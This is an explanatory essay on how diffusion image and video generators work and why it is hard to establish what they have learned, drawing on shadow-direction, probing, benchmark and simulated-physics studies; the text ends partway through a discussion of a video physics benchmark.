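# Why it is hard to say what an image or video generator has learned

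## How image and video generators work

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that turns random noise into an image or a video by removing the noise in many steps. Most systems that make pictures from a written description, called a prompt, work this way. The idea dates from 2015, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel were the first to produce high-quality images with it, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020).

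The central part is a neural network called the denoiser. It receives a noisy image and a number giving the noise level, and it outputs an estimate of the clean image or, equivalently, of the noise. Its developers supply pictures and a way of scoring the estimates, but they write no rules about faces, shadows or perspective. Anything the network encodes about faces is there because it improved the score, and nobody recorded where in the network it is stored or in what form.

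### Training the denoiser

Training begins with a large collection of images, usually with captions. A program picks an image $x$ and a noise level $\sigma$ at random and adds $\sigma\epsilon$ to it, where $\epsilon$ is an image-sized array of random draws from a standard bell curve. At a small $\sigma$ the picture looks grainy; at a large one nothing of it remains visible. The denoiser $D$ processes the result, and the program then nudges the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the estimate lands a little closer to $x$. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, write the objective in roughly this form, apart from a weight on each noise level:

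$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\epsilon,\,\sigma}\; \lVert D_\theta(x+\sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma) - x \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the squared difference between the estimate and the true image as small as possible, on average over training images, noise samples and noise levels.

Ho and colleagues had their network predict the noise $\epsilon$ instead of the image. The two tasks differ only in how much weight they give each noise level. If the noisy image is $z = x + \sigma\epsilon$, then an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the image implies an estimate $(z-\hat{x})/\sigma$ of the noise, and the squared error of the noise estimate is that of the image estimate divided by $\sigma^2$. But the weighting matters a good deal. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel photographs, Ho and colleagues trained noise predictors with the weighting derived from probability theory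 and with a simpler one that gives less weight to nearly clean images. The simpler weighting cut the FID, a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images, from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better).

Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models use a variant of diffusion called rectified flow. It mixes image and noise along a straight line, $z = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$, and trains the network to predict $\epsilon - x$, the direction from the image to the noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this also amounts to noise prediction with a different loss weighting. Calling such systems diffusion models, as *ConceptAttention* (2025) does, is harmless for most purposes.

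Squared error has one consequence worth keeping in mind. Many different clean images could lie behind one very noisy image, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average. At high noise, as Karras and colleagues show, the best possible output approaches the mean of the whole dataset, which is a blur. (For a finite training set one can write this best possible denoiser down exactly, a fact that becomes important for memorisation.)

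### From noise to a picture

A single application of the denoiser to pure noise therefore yields something useless. Generation works because the program moves only part of the way towards each estimate. In the simplest version of the procedure that Karras and colleagues describe, a step from noise level $\sigma$ down to $\sigma'$ is a weighted average:

$$z' = \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\, z + \left(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right) D(z,\sigma)$$

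For example, going from noise level 10 to 8 keeps 80% of the current noisy image and mixes in 20% of the estimate. The new image is slightly less noisy, so fewer clean images are compatible with it and the next estimate is slightly sharper. This repeats until no noise remains. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as coarse-to-fine refinement, in which broad structure appears before detail.

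Each application of the denoiser is one denoising step. Only the partly denoised image passes from one step to the next, and the prompt stays the same. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and added a little fresh noise after each. Karras and colleagues needed 35 runs of the network per image. Developers have since cut the number further by distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce in a few steps what the original does in many. *NanoFLUX* (2026) describes one such model, FLUX.1-Schnell, which needs four steps.

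If the program adds no new noise after the start, the starting noise is the only source of randomness. The same prompt and starting noise then produce the same picture, so an experimenter can change one thing inside the network and attribute any difference in the output to that change.

### One prompt through the whole system

FLUX.1, an image generator that Black Forest Labs released in 2024, can produce a 512×512-pixel image from the prompt "a red fox on a frozen lake."

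The prompt first goes through text encoders, separate networks that turn words into vectors (lists of numbers). FLUX.1 has two. T5-XXL, a language model, produces one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). CLIP, a network that other researchers trained to match pictures with captions, produces a single vector for the whole prompt. According to *SHIFT* (2026), the token vectors enter the denoiser alongside the image, while the single vector and the noise level together adjust the computation throughout the network. Esser and colleagues kept the encoders frozen while they trained the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 3, whose design FLUX.1 builds on, so some of the generator's apparent grasp of language came from the encoders' earlier training.

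The fox starts as a 64×64 grid of random values, which is smaller than the finished picture because the generator works on a compressed form of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people cannot perceive, and that a diffusion model working on pixels wastes computation on it. So they first trained an encoder network to compress an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder network to restore the image. Noising and denoising then happen only on latents. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, used Stable Diffusion's encoder, which reduces a 256×256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, arranged as a 32×32 grid with four numbers at each point. According to the textbook *Generative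 Models* (2026), nearly all large image and video generators now work on latents, so the $x$ in their training objective is a latent.

The denoiser now runs, step after step, on the latent, the noise level and the encoded prompt. Generators usually add guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect. In the method of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, training blanks out the prompt at random for some of the examples, so that a single network learns to denoise both with and without one. During generation the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

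$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing) + s\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)\,]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ the blank and $s$ the guidance strength. At $s=1$ the prompt has its ordinary effect. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) set $s$ to 8 when they compared their generator with its predecessors. FLUX.1[dev], one of the released versions of FLUX.1, takes the guidance strength as an extra input. Ho and Salimans found that higher values make pictures more faithful but less varied. Higher values also make it harder to tell what the generator has learned. With $s$ above 1, the program no longer draws from the distribution that the denoiser learned to approximate, so if every fox comes out in the same pose, the cause may be the guidance rather than the training data.

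After the last step, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in one pass, adding some detail of its own. Podell and colleagues retrained the encoder and decoder to improve fine local detail in SDXL's images, while the denoiser still did most of the composition. So some of the texture of the fox's fur comes from the decoder, which never received the word "fox".

### Two designs of denoiser

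A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using its parameters, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces while processing a particular input are its activations. Parameters stay fixed after training, but activations change with the prompt, the starting noise and the denoising step.

The older denoiser design is the U-Net, which researchers first built to outline structures in medical images. It consists mainly of convolutions, small filters that slide across the grid and compute each output from a small neighbourhood. The first half of the network shrinks the grid in stages, so later filters cover more of the picture. The second half enlarges the grid again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the matching stages of the first half. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, and the one in SDXL has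 2.6 billion.

Convolutions need many layers to connect distant parts of a picture, and they have no obvious way to take in words. Attention can connect distant parts in a single layer and can also take in words. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each position. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the second position's value the first takes in. The result is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query. In the cross-attention of Rombach and colleagues, the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the prompt, so each region of the picture can draw on particular words.

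Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the attention-based design behind language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent into square patches, turns each patch into a token with a label for its position, and passes the tokens through a stack of similar blocks. A latent of $I \times I$ points cut into patches of $p \times p$ gives $(I/p)^2$ tokens. A 32×32 latent with $p=2$ therefore gives 256 tokens, and halving the patch width quadruples that number. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.27 on 256×256 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which was better than every earlier diffusion model. *oboro* (2025) dates the dominance of U-Nets to about 2023 and lists Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora among the systems that later moved to transformers.

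Apart from its patches and their position labels, a diffusion transformer has no built-in notion of space and learns spatial structure from data, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. If it treats neighbouring points as related, it learned to do so in training, whereas a U-Net does so by design.

Esser and colleagues then had the transformer process the prompt together with the image. Text tokens and image tokens each have their own parameters but share one attention operation, so information flows in both directions, and the network revises its representation of the words as it processes the picture. FLUX.1 has 19 of these "double-stream" blocks, followed by 38 "single-stream" blocks in which text and image tokens share parameters as well. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) found no documentation of the developers' reasons for using both kinds.

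### What changes for video

Video generators use the same objective and loop as image generators, but their latent also has a time axis. The denoiser usually works on the whole clip at once rather than frame by frame, so attention can relate the fox in the first second to the fox in the third. Full attention compares every token with every other, so a clip with 16 times as many tokens as a still image requires 256 times as many comparisons.

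The distinction between image and video generators is also becoming less clear. Black Forest Labs says it trained FLUX 3 jointly on images, video, audio and action prediction (*Black Forest Labs Unveils FLUX 3*, July 2026). If such a model makes a still image that correctly shows the splash of a stone in water, it may have learned this from video.

### Why methods made for language models do not carry over directly

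Image generators are hard to examine with the many tools built for language models, even though a diffusion transformer is also a transformer. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for studying image generators, attributes this difficulty to their structure. A generator is a stack of separately trained networks, so a failure to draw a frozen lake could originate in the text encoder, the denoiser, the guidance or the decoder. A tool that reads only the denoiser will miss failures that originate in the other three.

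The denoiser also runs many times over the same picture. A language model runs repeatedly too, but each run adds to the text without changing the earlier words. A denoiser revises the whole image at every step, using the same parameters at a different noise level each time. An activation that tracks fur in late steps may track something else in early ones, before any fur is visible.

An image generator's activity is also spread across many positions, blocks and steps. For a 512×512-pixel image, *DifFRACT* (2026) counts 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions in FLUX.1. Over 57 blocks and only four steps, that makes about 350,000 activation vectors. In a language model, an investigator can often concentrate on the last position in the text, since the next word comes from there. In an image generator, no single position contains all the information about an object such as a fox.

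Finally, the output is hard to measure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so an experimenter can alter an activation and measure how much one word's probability changes. A denoiser returns thousands of continuous numbers, and to decide whether the result is more fox-like, someone has to look at it or apply another network, often CLIP, which makes errors of its own. In an experiment that illustrates the difficulty, Prakash and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts with and without spectacles to train an intervention that adds spectacles to images from SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. The intervention worked in the shrinking half of the U-Net for the cartoon lion Simba, but worked best in the enlarging half for the film pirate Jack Sparrow. These are single examples, but they suggest that a generator may not represent spectacles in just one place.

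### Which generators outsiders can examine

All such work requires the model's parameters, which developers call weights when they release them, and the best-known generators of late 2026 are closed. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, two of the leading models compared in *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026), run only on servers their owners control. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) lists Ideogram V4.5 and the company's own FLUX.2 [pro] as closed. The company's newest generator, FLUX 3.1 Image, went on sale on December 3. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) places it above Nano Banana 2.1 in third-party rankings and offers the weights to companies under licence. Outsiders can send prompts to a closed system and study the output, but they cannot even confirm from the pictures that it works by diffusion.

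Strong open-weight models available as of October 2026 included FLUX 3 Image Klein with 5.6 billion parameters, Qwen-Image 2.1 with 7 billion and Krea 2 with 12.9 billion. In Black Forest Labs' internal tests, the Klein model outscored both Ideogram V4.5 and FLUX.2 [pro]. Research on the inner workings of image generators still relies mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.x, SDXL, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which date from 2022 to 2024. Prakash and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo, and *DifFRACT* concentrates on FLUX.1, with an extension to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Newer models differ in ways that could matter. For example, FLUX.2-klein-4B, which *EagleDepth* (2026) uses as the basis for a depth-estimation system, takes its text features from a general-purpose language model, Qwen3-4B, instead of the older encoders. Findings about FLUX.1 may well hold for FLUX.2-klein-4B,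 but they need to be checked.

Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. Podell and colleagues published SDXL's code and weights, and argued that the secrecy of closed models keeps others from assessing them properly. But they trained SDXL on what they call an internal dataset. A researcher can inspect all 2.6 billion parameters of SDXL's denoiser but has no list of training images to check for a particular photograph.

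## Four claims about what a model has learned

Even a researcher who holds every parameter of a generator has to decide what "it has learned X" means before looking for X inside. People use the phrase for at least four claims:

- **Behaviour:** the model can produce X.
- **Presence:** information about X is in its activations.
- **Use:** the model relies on that information when it generates.
- **Mechanism:** someone can state the computation that yields X and predict new cases from it.

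These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to prove one and then state a different one as the conclusion. For example, a generator that draws shadows falling in the right direction might not represent the position of the light.

### Behaviour: the shadows come out right

A behavioural claim is that a model produces X at a stated rate over a stated range of prompts, input pictures and starting noise. It concerns only the model's outputs. The evidence for it is a count of how often the model produces X on inputs where it could have gone wrong.

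The evidence is good for shadows. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, removed objects' shadows from photographs and had FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing version of FLUX.1, draw new ones. The instruction didn't mention a direction. Three annotators working blind found that the new shadow fell in the correct direction in 85.9% of scenes. Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026), in *Shedding Light*, had 16 models paint grey spheres into photographs of rooms and estimated the apparent direction of the light from the shading. The median error ranged from 11.4° for the best model to 34.8° for the worst.

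But a shadow's direction does not determine the light's position, because lamps at many distances and heights can cast a shadow the same way. Morita and colleagues themselves caution that recovering a coarse direction on the screen is not the same as recovering the light source. In sunlight, where shadows on level ground run parallel, a network could get every shadow's direction right by copying the nearest shadow already in the picture.

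Copying the direction of one post's shadow to another fails under a lamp, because posts on opposite sides of it cast shadows in opposite directions. In a similar test, Giroux and colleagues compared two spheres in the same room, where the true light directions differ, and measured how closely each model reproduced the difference. The median discrepancy was 5° or less for 12 of the 16 models. They conclude that most models do more than blend each sphere into its surroundings, which is probably right. But 5° is not a small error here, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 fell short by only 7.3° even though its spheres showed hardly any variation. A network could also infer each light direction from the surfaces near that sphere, without estimating the lamp's position.

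### Presence: the activations carry the information

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives an exact sense to "carries information". An internal state $R$ carries information about a property $z$ if knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty $H$ about $z$:

$$I(R,z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R) > 0$$

The claim that information about a property is present in a model's activations is very weak on its own. A photograph of a lit room carries information about the lamp, and so does any layer that processes the photograph without discarding that information. A useful presence claim therefore specifies a layer, a denoising step and a method of limited power for extracting the information. The usual method is a probe, a small model trained to predict the property from the activations. If a simple probe succeeds on pictures it was not trained on, the information is present in a form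 that a simple operation can extract.

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) added noise to real photographs, ran Stable Diffusion on them, and trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to decide whether a given shadow belonged to a given object. On new photographs, the classifier ranked a true pair above a false one 95.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

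This shows that the network has information about which shadow goes with which object, but not that it has information about the light's position. The shadows were also already in the photographs, not drawn by the network. To test for position, one could generate scenes with lamps at known places and train a probe to output the lamps' coordinates from early steps, before any shadow is visible. At later steps, the probe may be inferring the light's position from the finished shadow, which would not show what information the network used to draw it.

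A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Zhan and colleagues ran the same test on OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, and on DINOv2, which turns pictures into general-purpose numerical descriptions. OpenCLIP scored 94.9% and DINOv2 scored 95.8%. Neither network draws anything, so neither can be using the information to draw shadows. Yetman compares this kind of information to what a map of Toronto carries about the ink available at the printing works, which nobody uses to find their way.

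### Use: changing the information changes the picture

The model uses information about X if altering only that information in its activations changes the output in the way a change in X would. The evidence therefore has to come from an intervention. If the network's supposed estimate of the lamp's position is shifted to the left, shadows should move to the right, highlights should move to the left, and the objects should stay as they were. Damaging a layer and finding that the shadows get worse proves little, since damaging almost any layer makes something worse. Yetman, whose conditions for representation include both carrying information and playing a causal role in behaviour, gives the example of soaking up spilled milk with the same map, which would not be using the information it carries.

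There is evidence that Stable Diffusion uses what it encodes about scene geometry. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) reports that the model's activations encode relative depth and the division between main object and background, and that interventions support a causal link from this encoding to the finished image. The paper suggests looking for lighting next.

Erel, Dabral and colleagues (2025) came closer to the shadow case in *PractiLight*. They took 100 pairs of pictures that differed only in lighting and, for each picture, found a starting noise from which Stable Diffusion 1.5 would rebuild it. While the network rebuilt one picture of a pair, they inserted activations from the other. The result came closest to the other picture when the activations were from the self-attention layers, in which parts of the image draw on one another. So these layers carry something that affects lighting.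 But the experiment copied all of a layer's activations at once, which may have included the outlines of shadows that were already forming, so a network with no estimate of the lamp's position could give the same result.

If a cleaner experiment isolated an estimate of the lamp's position, and changing that estimate moved the shadows, this would show that the network uses the estimate. It would not show how the network computes the estimate or how it gets from there to a shadow on the floor.

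### Mechanism: someone can state the computation

A mechanism claim lists the steps from input to output, says where in the network each one happens, and predicts what the network will do in cases nobody has tried. Geometry shows what one candidate would look like. Let a lamp hang at height $H$ above the point $g$ on a level floor, and let a post of height $h < H$ stand at $b$. The tip of its shadow falls at

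$$s = b + \frac{h}{H-h}\,(b-g)$$

If a lamp is three metres above the ground and a one-metre post stands two metres from the point directly below it, the post casts a shadow one metre long. Raising the lamp to five metres shortens the shadow to half a metre. A network that calculated shadows this way would have to estimate $g$, $H$, $b$ and $h$ and combine them, and an investigator could look for each estimate and change it.

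Some software works roughly like this because its developers built it to. *Embedding Physical Reasoning into Diffusion-Based Shadow Generation Under the Sun and Sky* (2025) describes a generator that predicts a light direction, combines it with the recovered shapes in the scene to get a rough map of where the shadow should lie, and then refines the map. Developers of general-purpose generators don't build in such a step, so researchers have to look for one. In two example scenes, Erel and colleagues found that regions showing a reflection attended to the light source in early steps and to similar-looking regions later. This is consistent with a network that uses information about the light source, but attention shows only where information could flow, not what the network computes from it.

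Complete explanations are a long way off. In FLUX.1, *DifFRACT* traces circuits, which are connected sets of internal features that together do an identifiable job. But each of its graphs accounts for only one feature at one position in one denoising step.

### Why outputs alone cannot fix the mechanism

Behavioural tests may never settle the mechanism, however many are run. The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic reason for this doubt in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation of up to an hour. Programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types out the next line. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it answers sensibly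 whatever anyone says to it.

Applied to image generators, the argument runs as follows:

1. With its settings fixed and no noise added after the start, a generator's picture depends only on the prompt and the starting noise.
2. Computers store both with limited precision and length, so the number of possible inputs is finite.
3. A table could therefore list every input beside the picture the generator makes from it, and a machine that only looked up rows would return the same picture as the generator every time.
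4. The two machines work differently. In particular, the lookup machine never estimates where a lamp is.
5. So no set of outputs, not even the complete set, determines the computation that produced them.

Block went further and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that intelligence depends on the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its processes. The argument above requires only that two different computations can have the same outputs, so it does not depend on Block's larger conclusion.

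A lookup table with an entry for every prompt and starting noise would be too large to exist. At 16 bits for each of the 4,096 numbers in the latent of a 256×256 picture, a single prompt has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible starting noises, a figure with nearly 20,000 digits. If the 860 million parameters of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser only stored latents of that size, one parameter per number, they would hold about 210,000 pictures. Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) calculates the corresponding limit for Block's machine. Even with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about $10^{-35}$ metres across), which Shieber calls a gross overestimate of what matter can store, the machine could keep up a conversation for only about 27 seconds. Block had anticipated such objections and answered that the machine need only be logically possible. That answer is fair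 as an argument against a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't support the suspicion that an actual generator, with a limited file size, is a lookup table.

The reply therefore rules out the complete table. Success on new cases also rules out smaller tables, because a machine that only looks up rows cannot return anything for an input it has not stored.

Memory limits rule out storing everything, but they leave many compact computations that the network could be using. Block himself suggests a hybrid, with a modest store of conversations and a "bag of tricks" to extend it. The equivalent for shadows would be a stock of remembered shadow shapes plus a rule for turning them to match their neighbours. This would fit into 860 million parameters and handle many new scenes without representing a lamp.

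It can also be unclear whether test images are new to a generator. Giroux and colleagues used room photographs from a dataset published in 2019, and these may have been among a generator's undisclosed training images.

File size is a fact about the inside of the machine, so anyone who appeals to it has given up the idea that outputs are enough. Block makes the same point against people who would exclude his machine because it searches inefficiently.

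*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) recounts a well-known example of a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network first memorised its training examples, then developed a general method, and then shed the memorised answers. Memorisation and the general method give the same answers on the training examples. Testing the network on new sums tells them apart, but identifying the general method requires looking inside the network.

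### Which training images are responsible is a separate question

All four claims describe the finished network, not how it acquired the ability. Training data attribution studies that history by trying to identify the training examples that caused an output. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of research in its review of 81 studies, counting 16 on data attribution and 35 on the analysis of latent spaces.

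If retraining a generator without any photographs of street lamps ruined its night-time shadows, we would know that those photographs mattered, but not whether the network had learned from them a way of locating lamps or a stock of shadows to adapt. Conversely, a full description of the network's computation would not show whose photographs it had learned from, since different collections could have produced the same computation.

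### What makes an explanation testable

The claim that "the model understands light" is hard to refute. Giroux and colleagues found median errors of about 12° when the light came from the front and 42° when it came from above and behind, and one could describe either result as understanding, perhaps imperfect. A testable explanation rules out some results. If the network locates the lamp and projects shadows from it, posts on opposite sides of the lamp should not get parallel shadows, and changing the network's internal estimate of the lamp's position should move the shadows. If either prediction fails, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

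Such a claim must also explain the result better than a simpler account does. Morita and colleagues had to show that the direction of the new shadows came from the generator and not from their procedure, in which other models estimated the direction from the edited picture. The estimates matched the truth 30.7% of the time when they supplied a random direction, which is about the rate expected from guessing among three options. The figure was 67.9% when they supplied the true direction and 65.0% when the generator determined it. A probe's result can be compared with that of the same probe on a network that does not generate, and by that standard the 95.4% for shadow pairing is not evidence of anything specific to generators.

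Finally, the explanation has to hold on cases that were not used to form it. This matters most after a wide search, because a wide enough search will turn up something that looks right by luck. For *DifFRACT*, the researchers inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They formed each hypothesis on one representative prompt, then intervened across grids of prompts in ten experiments. Annotators compared the altered and unaltered images without knowing which was which. In one experiment, the researchers tried to overcome the generator's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Altering features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than altering the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than altering features chosen only because they were active at the same time. Five of the ten experiments had only one human annotator.

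## What convincing pictures and videos show

Nearly everything developers publish about a new generator is behavioural evidence. Most of it consists of two scores, which measure how realistic the pictures are as a group and how well they match their prompts.

### What a quality score measures

The usual score for realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A program passes thousands of real and generated images through Inception, an older network whose developers trained it to name the objects in photographs, and records the activations near its last layer. For each set of images it computes the mean $\mu$ of these activations and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated, the score is

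$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

No term in this formula refers to an individual picture. A program that only returned random photographs from the training set would get an almost perfect FID if the real images in the comparison came from that same set. They often do. Ho and colleagues, for example, computed their CIFAR-10 score against the training images. We therefore can't tell from a low FID whether a generator has learned to make new pictures or is copying old ones.

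An average can also hide things that a generator leaves out. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, consider FID too coarse to reveal such gaps and looked for them one concept at a time. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, the web collection behind four older generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky), and had each generator draw a new picture from every caption. DINOv2 turned the real and generated pictures into numerical descriptions. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites such a description as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, then broke each one down into some of 32,000 visual concepts. If concept $k$ has average activation $\bar a_k$ in the real pictures and $\bar a'_k$ in the generated ones, the comparison is

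$$\delta_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\bar a'_k-\bar a_k)}}$$

A value of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its value is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents were suppressed, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds were exaggerated.

Vague captions do not explain these omissions, because the real photographs had the same captions. A generator that drew faithfully from the distribution of its training data would include bird feeders about as often as the photographs do, whether or not the caption mentions them. Guidance might explain the omissions, and repeating the comparison at a guidance strength of 1 would help to tell whether the denoiser or the guidance is responsible. A generator may also draw DVD discs so badly that DINOv2 doesn't register them, in which case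 the comparison would count them as missing. All four generators date from 2022 or 2023, so these particular gaps may have closed since.

### Counting, position and colour

The most common test of prompt following is GenEval. According to *FiRe* (2026), it has 550 short prompts covering single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colours, relative position, and attribute binding (giving the right colour to the right object). An object-detection network checks each picture for the objects, colours and relations in the prompt, according to *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026). A companion test, DPG-Bench, uses 1,065 long prompts, and a question-answering network checks the details one by one.

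*Nucleus-Image* (2026), which introduces a generator of that name, reports these GenEval scores for it and for Qwen-Image, an open-weight generator from Alibaba:

| | Counting | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Nucleus-Image | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The two have the same overall score but different weaknesses. Both score higher overall than OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which scored 0.84. These figures date from April 2026 and the leading generators as of December are newer, so the figures probably understate what the best systems can do.

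Image generators have become much better at placing objects where the prompt asks. On GenEval's position task, FLUX.1 [dev] scores 0.22 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scores 0.34. The task uses four relations (left, right, above and below), so a generator that drew both objects but ignored the relation would succeed about a quarter of the time. By that standard, FLUX.1 had hardly learned to use the word "left", while Nucleus-Image plainly has. Finding no mechanism for spatial relations inside FLUX.1 therefore reveals little about newer systems.

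Generators also score above chance on attribute binding. A generator that drew both objects and both colours but paired them at random would be right half the time. But GenEval tests binding only with colours. *SANEval* (2026) adds 1,000 prompts each for shape and texture, and *FiRe* describes GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval on which scores are less likely to cluster near the top.

A good GenEval score may also depend on more than the image generator. *Lens* (2026) publishes the instructions given to a language model that rewrites each GenEval prompt before the generator receives it. The language model gets the test's list of required objects, counts, colours and positions, and has to write a prompt that is easy to draw "in a way that GenEval can verify". The score therefore measures the language model and the generator together. Even if the generator worked alone, its score would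 not show whether it places a cup to the left of a plate by applying a general rule or by adapting familiar layouts. Distinguishing the two requires controlled tests on combinations known to be absent from training, which a later section describes.

### Colliding balls and the nearest training case

Physics makes a sharper test because a physical law determines the right answer even for events that nobody has filmed. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* to study whether a video generator can learn a physical law from videos. They trained generators from scratch on simulated videos, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

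The videos showed coloured balls in two dimensions. In one set a ball moved at constant speed, in another a thrown ball fell under gravity, and in a third two balls collided without losing energy. For a collision, the velocity of the first ball afterwards is

$$v_1' = \frac{(m_1-m_2)\,v_1+2m_2v_2}{m_1+m_2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the velocities before. All the balls had the same density, so the picture contains everything needed to work out the answer. A network that had learned this rule would be right at any speed.

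Kang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers of 22.5 to 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos of each kind. Each model received the first three frames, enough to determine the balls' speeds, and generated the rest. The researchers located the balls in the generated frames and compared their velocities with the simulator's. The test videos used new speeds and sizes, some within the training range and some outside it.

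Within the range of the training data, the results were close to perfect. For a ball moving at constant speed, with training speeds from about 1 to 4, the largest network trained on the most data had an average error of 0.012, and the measuring procedure alone contributes 0.010. Outside that range, the same network's error was 0.427. More data and larger networks did not reliably reduce this error. A mid-sized network's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

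The low error inside the range is weaker evidence than it looks. With 3 million videos of a scene that has only a few adjustable quantities, some training video is nearly identical to any test video, and copying it would give almost the right answer. So Kang and colleagues also trained the network on slow and fast balls, left out all the speeds in between, and then showed it a ball at medium speed. The generated ball usually kept its speed if the gap was narrow, but drifted towards one of the training speeds if the gap was wide. For collisions, they left out square blocks of speed combinations. The network did well on blocks surrounded by training cases and badly on those at the edge. Pure copying would not explain why it filled some gaps correctly, but a network that had learned a general law would also have done well at the edge.

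Two further experiments tested what happens when the training set contains no close match. In the first, a network trained only on fast balls moving right made slow balls speed up. When the researchers added mirror-image videos to the training set, a slow ball moving right would sometimes turn round and move left, apparently because a fast ball moving left had become the closest match. In the second, the training set contained only red balls and blue squares. Given the opening frames of a video, the network turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 test cases. Kang and colleagues then compared attributes in pairs and found that a match in colour mattered most, followed by size, velocity and shape. They conclude that when a case is unlike the training data, the networks imitate the closest training case.

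Video generators did better with new combinations of familiar objects. In a more complicated simulated world, every scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible sets. Kang and colleagues kept ten sets for testing. People judged 67% of the test videos physically abnormal after training on six of the other sets, but only 10% after training on all 60. The amount of training data also grew tenfold between the two. Network size mattered too, since people judged 24% of the videos abnormal when a smaller network was trained on all 60 sets.

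It is unclear how far this applies to commercial generators. The networks were tiny, and each was trained on one small world. Within the training range, many false laws predict the same videos as the true one, so they get the same training score. These networks had no other footage that might have favoured the true law. A generator trained on millions of hours of varied video might be better able to learn it.

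### What large video generators do with gravity

Later work has not overturned the finding about extrapolation. A 2026 evaluation by Huberman and colleagues, cited in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026), again found that larger video models fail to extend basic mechanics beyond their training data. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of full-sized generators. It gave ten video generators the first frame of a simulated household scene, such as a book sliding into a can, and a prompt with numerical values for gravity, friction and starting speed.

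To estimate the gravity in a generated video, Li and colleagues reran the simulator on the same scene with many values of gravity and picked the value whose motion best matched the video's. They had to hold friction fixed because a sliding object slows down at a rate of $\mu g$, the product of the coefficient of friction and gravity, so many combinations of the two produce the same motion.

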